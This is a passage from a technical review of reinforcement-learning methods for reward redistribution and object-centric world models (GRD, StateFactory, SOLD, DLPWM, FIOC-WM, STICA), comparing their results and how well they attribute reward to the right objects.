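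The proof depends heavily on faithfulness, which is easy to overlook. It expresses the reward as a weighted sum of functions of the state and action, sums it over each episode, and solves for the weights by least squares with a penalty on large weights. This always gives a single answer, but in the two-feature example the penalty favours the wrong one. GRD can therefore rule out a misleading variable only if that variable sometimes differs from the real cause in the data.

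Zhang and colleagues tested GRD on eight simulated robots, which received their whole reward at the end of episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Over five seeds, GRD beat three other methods of redistributing rewards on every task. In HalfCheetah, it scored about 15,000 and the best alternative about 12,500. A version whose policy received all the variables did worse than full GRD on every task, so part of the benefit came from hiding some variables from the policy.

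The strength of the penalty on links mattered. The table gives the results for Swimmer after a million steps.

| Penalty on links from state to reward | Average return | Share of state variables linked to reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159 | 78% |
| 0.000003 | 220 | 50% |
| 0.000005 | 262 | 66% |
| 0.00005 | 158 | 17% |

Zhang and colleagues think that the largest penalty removed variables that the reward depends on (false omission), and that a penalty near zero kept redundant ones (false reliance). Results at intermediate penalties varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 100, so the best setting is uncertain. For a new task, there is also no obvious way to choose the penalty except to try several and compare returns.

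In the Ant task, 84 of the 111 state variables are unused. When Zhang and colleagues added noise to these variables during testing, GRD's performance didn't change, while the other methods' performance fell. As with CBM, the policy never received the noisy variables, because GRD had learned from the data to exclude them. The unused variables weren't misleading, though, so a harder test would include a variable that usually accompanies a high return and then reverse that relationship.

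Unlike a reward function fitted to a fixed set of comparisons, GRD's reward model can learn from new returns. If the policy exploits an error in the predicted rewards, the next episode's true return will be lower than predicted, and the model can learn from the difference. The alternating experiment by Tien and colleagues suggests that new data isn't always enough, but comparisons only rank two trajectories, whereas a return also gives the size of the prediction error.

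### StateFactory and descriptions in words

*Latent Reward* (2024) argues that selecting the state variables related to the reward isn't enough. Its method, LaRe, instead uses a language model's knowledge of the task to define several measures of performance. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents StateFactory, which describes the current state and the goal as objects with attributes. It then measures how similar the two descriptions are, instead of fitting a reward function.

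The method works on text, such as the messages in a text adventure. At each step, a language model updates a list of objects with their attributes, for example a mug whose location is the table. It also turns the written goal into the same format and revises it as the agent learns more about its surroundings. A second model, which represents short texts as lists of numbers, then measures the similarities. The predicted reward is

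r̂ = average over goal objects k of max over state objects i of [ sim(name k, name i) × average attribute similarity ]

Suppose the goal is a hot mug in the cabinet, and the mug is hot but still on the table. If "hot" matches "hot" with a similarity of 1 and "table" matches "cabinet" with a similarity of 0.2, the reward is 1 × (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. It rises to 1 when the hot mug is in the cabinet. Whether a lamp is lit or the mug is blue doesn't affect the reward unless the goal includes it.

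Shen and colleagues also built a benchmark, RewardPrediction, with 2,454 trajectories from five text environments, which cover household tasks (AlfWorld), school science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop), stacking blocks (BlocksWorld) and adventure games (TextWorld). In successful trajectories, the true reward rises evenly from 0 to 1, with some random steps added at the ends so that length alone doesn't reveal the reward. Trajectories of random actions have a reward of 0.

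The error measure is a simplified EPIC distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards. In the table below, the judge is the same language model that StateFactory uses for its descriptions. It reads the trajectory and gives a score between 0 and 1.

| Method | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
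| Reward model trained on AlfWorld | 0.212 | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.596 | 0.414 | 0.476 |
| Reward model trained on all five | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |
| Language model as judge | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |

Reward models trained on one environment did well there and badly elsewhere, with an average increase in error of 138%. The one trained on WebShop scored 0.707 on AlfWorld and TextWorld, the score of an uncorrelated prediction. Shen and colleagues conclude that such models learn surface patterns of their training environment. StateFactory, which had no reward data, came close to the model trained on all five environments. Overall it also beat the judge, which has the same language model estimate the reward directly, but it lost to the judge in BlocksWorld and TextWorld, so explicit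 structure isn't always better.

The most useful experiment for the question of factoring compares four levels of structure:

| What StateFactory compares with the goal | Error |
|---|---|
| The raw text of the observation | 0.57 |
| A summary of the state in plain text | 0.43 |
| A list of objects, each described in one phrase | 0.35 |
| A list of objects with separate attributes | 0.30 |

Shen and colleagues explain that in a long text, one important change has little effect on the overall similarity. Representing objects separately reduces this problem, but a phrase such as "blue mug on the table" still mixes colour with location. If the goal is about location, the colour adds noise to the comparison. StateFactory also separates each object's attributes, so it can compare location alone.

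About half of the total improvement came from the first step, before any division into objects. The language model is given the goal when it writes its summary, so it can leave out whatever seems irrelevant. Much of the structural credit assignment in StateFactory therefore depends on how well the language model selects relevant details, and the benchmark had no misleading cues to test this.

The error also depends on the quality of the other components, and it rose to 0.45 with a weaker model for measuring similarity. That model often rated a contradiction of a description as at least as similar to it as a paraphrase. A reward that can't distinguish "the mug is hot" from "the mug is cold" is of little use for learning to heat a mug.

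Shen and colleagues also used StateFactory's predicted rewards to rank candidate actions from ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. This raised the success rate from 34.33% to 55.97% in AlfWorld, from 85% to 93% in BlocksWorld and from 22.63% to 35.03% in ScienceWorld. They compared this agent only with plain ReAct, so the results don't show whether ranking actions with the language model judge would have worked as well.

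Ranking a few sensible candidates also tests a reward function much less severely than a million steps of reinforcement learning. The learned rewards in Feeding and Reacher would probably have passed a similar test, since they could distinguish good recordings from bad ones. To find out whether an agent would learn to produce states that merely sound like the goal, one would have to train it directly on StateFactory's rewards.

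Another limitation of the benchmark is that its true reward counts an expert's steps, so opening a cabinet may earn as much as putting the mug inside. A method that measures progress sensibly could still lose points for weighting the steps differently.

### What each method needs in advance

| Method | Information about reward | Other requirements | What determines which factors matter |
|---|---|---|---|
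| RD2 | the total reward at every step | the number of parts, and factors or images | fit to the reward, with a penalty on large masks |
| GRD | the return of each episode | a list of variables that includes every cause, with fixed links between them | fit to returns and transitions, with a penalty on links |
| StateFactory | none | a written goal, observations in text and two pretrained models | the goal and the language model's knowledge |

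GRD needs less reward information than RD2, but it needs the state as a list of variables. RD2 can start from an image because its masks apply to regions of a feature map. These regions needn't correspond to whole objects, although the slots of an object-centric network should. StateFactory uses a language model's general knowledge instead of reward data. This works only if someone can express the goal in words and the model's knowledge covers the environment.

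None of the three methods starts from comparisons, so these results don't show how they would have done on the tasks where preference learning failed. The causes of those failures give some indication. In Reacher, a mask could have removed the joint speeds, whose link to the reward was weak and unnecessary. Itch Scratching lacked a variable for a completed scratch, which a language model might well supply if given an adequate description of the movement.

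Masks would not have helped in Feeding, because even a perfect selection of factors would keep the signed distance to the mouth. Correcting that error requires recordings from both sides of the face, or a person who knows beforehand that the distance matters regardless of its sign.

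## Objects learned from pixels

GRD's masks and the gates in the padded control tasks need a state that is already divided into variables, and SCoBots read their objects from the console's memory. A robot with only a camera has to find the objects itself. If it divides the scene badly, even a good method for selecting factors has to choose from the wrong ones.

### How slot attention divides an image

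The usual tool for this is *slot attention*, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. A network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one per location, and a fixed number of slots then compete for the locations:

1. Compute a score for how well each slot matches each location.
2. At each location, turn the scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots.
3. Give each slot the average of all the features, weighted by its shares.
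4. Combine this average with the slot's old contents, and repeat if necessary.

In symbols, the first three steps are

score(n, l) = q(slot n) · k(feature l) / √D

share(n, l) = exp(score(n, l)) / Σₘ exp(score(m, l))

input to slot n = Σₗ share(n, l) v(feature l) / Σₗ share(n, l)

where q, k and v are learned linear maps and D is the length of the vectors that q and k produce.

Suppose the tea robot's image has two locations, one showing a cup and the other a kettle. Slot 1 scores 2 for the cup and 0 for the kettle, and slot 2 scores the reverse. Slot 1 then gets a share of e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 of the cup and 0.12 of the kettle. If the features are single numbers, 10 for the cup and 20 for the kettle, slot 1 receives 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 20 = 11.2 and slot 2 receives 18.8. Each slot represents mainly one object but includes some of the other.

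The model learns its slots from the images alone. A decoder draws a small picture from each slot, along with a mask that shows where the picture belongs, and training reduces the difference between the combined picture and the original. The resulting division of the image may not suit the task. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) applied slots to a CartPole task, and the cart, the pole and their shadow all ended up in one slot. A method that selects whole slots could not keep the pole without also keeping the shadow.

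### SOLD and its reward predictor

SOLD is an agent that learns a world model made of slots and practises inside it. It works as follows:

1. Train the slots on about a million frames of random behaviour.
2. Train a transformer to predict the next slots from all the earlier slots and actions.
3. Train a second transformer to predict the reward from the slots so far.
4. Train an actor and a critic on imagined sequences of 15 steps, using the predicted rewards.
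5. Act in the real environment, store the experience, and keep adjusting every part, including the slots.

The last step matters because random behaviour rarely lifts a block off the table. When Mosbach and colleagues froze the slots after step 1, lifted blocks dissolved in the reconstructed images.

The reward predictor must take every slot as input because the target may be in any of them, but nothing ensures that it bases the reward on the right object. In SOLD's Reach tasks, a robot arm has to move its gripper to a target, and the reward is exp(−20d), where d is the distance between them in metres. Suppose a blue block always lies just to the left of the target in training. The predictor can then compute the reward equally well from the target's slot or the block's. If the target is 30 centimetres from its usual position beside the block at test time, a predictor that uses the block still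 predicts a reward of 1 when the gripper is at the old position, where the true reward is about 0.002.

The actor learns only from predicted rewards, so it would learn to go to that spot. SOLD's predictor keeps receiving true rewards, unlike the reward functions that Tien and colleagues fitted to comparisons. The true rewards could correct the predictor, but only after the agent had seen the block and the target apart.

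The design protects against one kind of false omission, in which the encoder drops an object because the reward can currently be predicted without it. Reward errors adjust the reward predictor but not the slots, so they don't push the encoder to do this. The actor can still learn to ignore that object's slot.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are leading agents whose world models represent the whole scene as a single state. In the "specific" tasks, the target is red or, in one version, the reddest object. In the "distinct" tasks, the target is the odd one out, so no single colour identifies it.

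| Task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, specific | 87.4 | 97.6 | 83.2 | 97.9 |
| Reach, reddest object | 45.6 | 79.1 | 39.2 | 91.1 |
| Push, specific | 97.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| Pick, specific | 96.7 | 87.6 | 22.9 | 85.8 |
| Reach, distinct | 14.6 | 31.4 | 11.3 | 91.8 |
| Reach, distinct among groups | 13.9 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 69.6 |
| Push, distinct | 70.0 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 80.6 |
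| Pick, distinct | 33.9 | 9.8 | 0.7 | 56.4 |

Slots help when the agent has to compare objects. The version without slots did far worse, even though it had about five times as many parameters. But the experiment doesn't test for false attribution, because the test scenes come from the same distribution as the training scenes and contain no cue that stops predicting reward.

Mosbach and colleagues also mapped the actor's attention in a pushing task. The attention was mainly on the robot and the block, but also on the goal marker, even 15 steps after the marker disappeared from view. Like the importance maps in Pong, this map indicates which objects the actor uses but not what it uses them for.

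### Slots that hold the same information

Giving a network several slots doesn't guarantee that it will put a different object in each. In *Binding Actions to Objects in World Models*, Biza, Platt and colleagues (2022) tested an older kind of slot model that doesn't use slot attention or redraw the image. It learns by predicting the next slots and keeping the representations of different states apart. The researchers measured the correlation between the model's slots, which is 1 if all of them contain the same information.

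In two of their environments, five objects stand on a 5-by-5 grid and each action moves one of them. The action specifies a position and a direction, so the model has to work out which object will move. The ordinary model failed, and Biza and colleagues then added *hard attention*, which assigns each action to exactly one slot. Accuracy in the table is how often the predicted state was closer to the true one than to any of the alternatives.

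| Environment | Model | Accuracy, 1 step | Accuracy, 10 steps | Slot correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | ordinary | 28.7% | 1.5% | 1.00 |
| 2D shapes | hard attention | 98.7% | 93.4% | 0.08 |
| 3D cubes | ordinary | 32.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| 3D cubes | hard attention | 97.3% | 79.2% | 0.21 |
| Pong | ordinary | 93.2% | 11.2% | 0.84 |
| Pong | hard attention | 92.9% | 9.6% | 0.85 |
| Space Invaders | ordinary | 97.1% | 74.9% | 0.82 |
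| Space Invaders | hard attention | 96.8% | 73.9% | 0.80 |

Hard attention made no difference in the Atari games. Biza and colleagues suggest this is because the player's actions directly move only the paddle or the spaceship, which gives the model little information for separating the other objects. The Space Invaders result shows that a model can predict well without separating its slots.

The figure for Pong is harder to interpret. The ball and the opponent's paddle move almost in unison, so their slots might be highly correlated even if the model separated them perfectly.

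Concept pruning, the remedy that worked in Pong, would fail with duplicate slots, because deleting the opponent's slot doesn't help if another slot also contains the opponent's position. Biza and colleagues didn't measure this effect because they trained no policies or reward predictors.

Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, observed a milder form of leakage that did affect the agent's attention. Their agent, STICA, stores the static background in a separate vector. When they removed this vector, one slot represented the background but also contained faint traces of other objects. The policy and value networks then attended heavily to the background, apparently because it contained some information about the objects.

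### Slots that switch objects

A slot can also switch from one object to another. Nishimoto and Matsubara show a sequence in which a purple cube disappears and a blue circle then moves to a different slot. They consider this harmless because their slots have no fixed order. That is reasonable for STICA's policy, which uses only the current set of slots.

Letting a slot switch between objects is less reasonable for a model that connects each slot with its own past, as SOLD's dynamics model does. Suppose a slot follows a cup at positions 10, 11 and 12 and then switches to a kettle at position 40. Neither object has moved much, but the slot's history contains a jump of 28. Switching would also undermine a fixed mask like GRD's. A mask that keeps slot 3 because it contains the cup would keep the lamp if slot 3 later switched to the lamp.

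How often this happens is unclear. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, mention occasional identity drift as a possible cause of their agent's failure, but they don't measure it.

### Disturbance when objects touch

Ferraro and colleagues measured how an object's representation changes around the moment a robot arm touches it. Their world model, DLPWM, uses *latent particles* instead of slot attention. Each particle has separate entries for an object's position, depth, scale, transparency and appearance. The researchers expected this separation to help policies cope with new combinations of shape and colour.

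DLPWM was trained on images of seven combinations of shape and colour and tested on two others. On those two, its reconstructions had a perceptual error of 0.064, compared with 0.096 for DreamerV3, and the two models' predictions were equally good.

Its policies did worse than DreamerV3's on an ordinary task, lifting a cube. They learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps but had trouble grasping and lifting it. Two ways of combining the particles gave similar results, with two seeds each. The policies never became good enough for the experimenters to test them on new shapes and colours.

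To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 contacts in ten episodes. The entries for the cube's position, scale and appearance changed noticeably around each contact. Some change is correct, because the gripper moves the cube when it touches it. But the changes began up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was only close to the cube.

Ferraro and colleagues call this shift a key driver of unstable learning in their abstract, but present it more cautiously as a hypothesis in the main text. The caution is justified because the measurements show that the disturbance occurs in the phase where the policy fails, but nobody removed it to see whether grasping improved. Grasping is also harder than reaching, and an approaching arm may hide part of the cube, which would change how the cube appears in the image even with a perfect encoder. Ferraro and colleagues propose giving the policy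 a running average of each object's representation as well as the current one. Their explanation would be much stronger if this restored grasping.

SOLD's results partly fit the hypothesis. In the specific tasks, it beat DreamerV3 at reaching but lost at pushing and picking. But it beat DreamerV3 in all the distinct tasks, including those with contact, so any disturbance in its slots was not severe enough to cancel their advantage.

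If the hypothesis is right, the representation fails during contact, just when the agent gets its highest rewards, for grasping and lifting. The reward predictor would then have to learn about these actions from the least reliable data. It might even learn to treat a disturbed cube as a sign of reward, though nobody has tested this in DLPWM.

### FIOC-WM and the interactions between objects

Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, make contact an explicit part of the world model. Their method, FIOC-WM, applies slot attention to the features of a pretrained vision network. It then divides each object's state into a constant part c, such as colour and shape, and a changing part d, such as position and velocity. At every step, a graph records which objects interact. Leaving out the noise, the model predicts

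next dᵢ = f(dᵢ, cᵢ, action) + Σⱼ g(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ)

where the sum covers only the objects j that are interacting with object i. If the arm is near the cube but the graph has no link between them, the arm adds nothing to the cube's predicted movement. Training also penalises changes in the constant part and encourages different slots to have different constant parts, which should make it harder for a slot to switch objects. These measures address drift and disturbance, but the encoder could still mix the arm and the cube before the graph comes into play.

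The policy's upper level chooses an interaction, and its lower level carries it out. To put a kettle on the stove, for example, the upper level first chooses contact between arm and kettle, then between kettle and stove. The upper level also gets a bonus for trying varied interactions, which might break some correlations created by the agent's behavior, as random actions did in the mazes.

However, the graph doesn't restrict FIOC-WM's reward predictor, which takes the complete state and the action as input. The predictor can therefore use the wrong object, just as SOLD's can.

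Feng and colleagues tested several simulated robots on changed tasks, some after extra training. The table gives success rates in percent. EIT is an object-centric agent without a world model.

| Change after training | Extra steps | FIOC-WM | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | EIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch: new colours | none | 91 | 90 | 95 | 92 |
| Fetch: one more object to push | none | 86 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
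| Fetch: pushing and switching combined | none | 81 | 66 | 65 | 73 |
| Kitchen: new sequence of subtasks | 200,000 | 73 | 59 | 62 | 65 |
| iGibson: new colour and size | 1 million | 79 | 62 | 65 | 70 |
| Libero: more and different objects | 1 million | 70 | 58 | 63 | 65 |

FIOC-WM did best in five of these six tests. TD-MPC2 and EIT did better when only the colours changed in Fetch, although the paper claims that FIOC-WM beats the other agents in every generalization task. FIOC-WM's advantage was clearer with more objects. After training with three objects, it succeeded 70% of the time with eight, compared with 62% for EIT and 44% for DreamerV3.

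On the first Libero task, where the robot puts household objects in a basket, removing FIOC-WM's interaction graph lowered success from 81% to 63%. Removing the upper level of its policy lowered success to 58%, so the gains don't come from the world model alone. The world model had learned from 2,000 episodes recorded by trained DreamerV3 agents. When it learned from random episodes instead, success fell to 64%, below DreamerV3's 65%, TD-MPC2's 76% and EIT's 78%.

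These experiments test more than average return in the training environment, but they don't test what happens when a correlation with reward breaks, because a new colour is unfamiliar rather than misleading. Three of the tests also include extra training, which gives an agent time to unlearn a misleading cue, so only the Fetch results show how the agents cope immediately.

### STICA and its causality scores

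STICA intervenes later, in the policy and value networks. A small network gives each slot k a *causality score* pₖ between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the attention that its output pays to the slot by this score:

new attention to slot k ∝ old attention to slot k × pₖ

Suppose the output gives 0.4 of its attention to a cup, 0.4 to a lamp and 0.2 to itself. If the cup's score is 0.9 and the lamp's is 0.1, multiplying by the scores reduces their weights to 0.36 and 0.04, while the output's own weight stays at 0.2. After rescaling to a total of 1, the cup gets 0.60, the lamp 0.07 and the output 0.33. The same scores weaken attention between slots with different scores, so less of the lamp's information can reach the output through the cup's slot.

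Nishimoto and Matsubara say that by "causality" they mean dependency between tokens, in this case slots and outputs, and not causal inference, so the method does less than its name suggests. The agent doesn't change an object to see whether the reward changes, so a lamp that is always lit when the water is hot could still get a high score. The scores also don't apply to the world model's reward predictor, so a false link there would still affect the rewards the policy learns from.

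STICA's main test was Safety Gym, where a simulated robot sees its surroundings from its own viewpoint and has to reach a green cylinder or press a green button while other objects get in the way. STICA builds on TWM, a world-model agent without slots. Returns are averages over three runs.

| Task | PPO | TWM | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | STICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier goal task | 5.00 | 9.89 | 19.13 | 8.00 | 13.63 |
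| Point robot, easier button task | 4.94 | 2.79 | 4.01 | 4.31 | 11.52 |
| Car robot, easier button task | 0.95 | 3.79 | 5.20 | 1.90 | 9.65 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 3.15 | 8.39 | 10.20 | 3.73 | 12.38 |

STICA also had the highest success rates in three tasks from another benchmark. The largest difference was in pushing a particular block to a goal, where it succeeded 33.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for DreamerV3.

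When Nishimoto and Matsubara removed parts of STICA on the two easier button tasks, the object-centric world model alone was only marginally better than TWM. Adding the transformer policy and value networks helped noticeably, and adding the causality scores produced a substantial further gain, so most of the benefit came from how the agent used its slots.

The value network attended almost exclusively to the green target when it had the scores, but spread its attention over many objects when it didn't. Attention is an uncertain guide to what a network has learned, so the focus on the target suggests correct attribution but doesn't establish it. When Feng and colleagues used attention weights to infer which of nine moving shapes interacted, the error was 0.41, compared with 0.27 for their best graph method.

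All of STICA's reported results are returns or success rates under training conditions, where the green target does earn the reward and stays green. Nishimoto and Matsubara also left out two tasks in which the target is the object that differs from the rest, because these don't match the idea behind the scores. In those tasks, a blue square can be the target in one episode and a distractor in the next, so a useful score would have to depend on the other objects too.

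Slots would make a direct test of attribution fairly easy. In the blue block example, an experimenter could replace the block's slot with one from a scene where the block is elsewhere, leave the target's slot alone, and see whether the predicted reward changes. If it does, the predictor relies on the block. The experimenter would first have to check for leakage, because the test requires slots that don't contain copies of each other.
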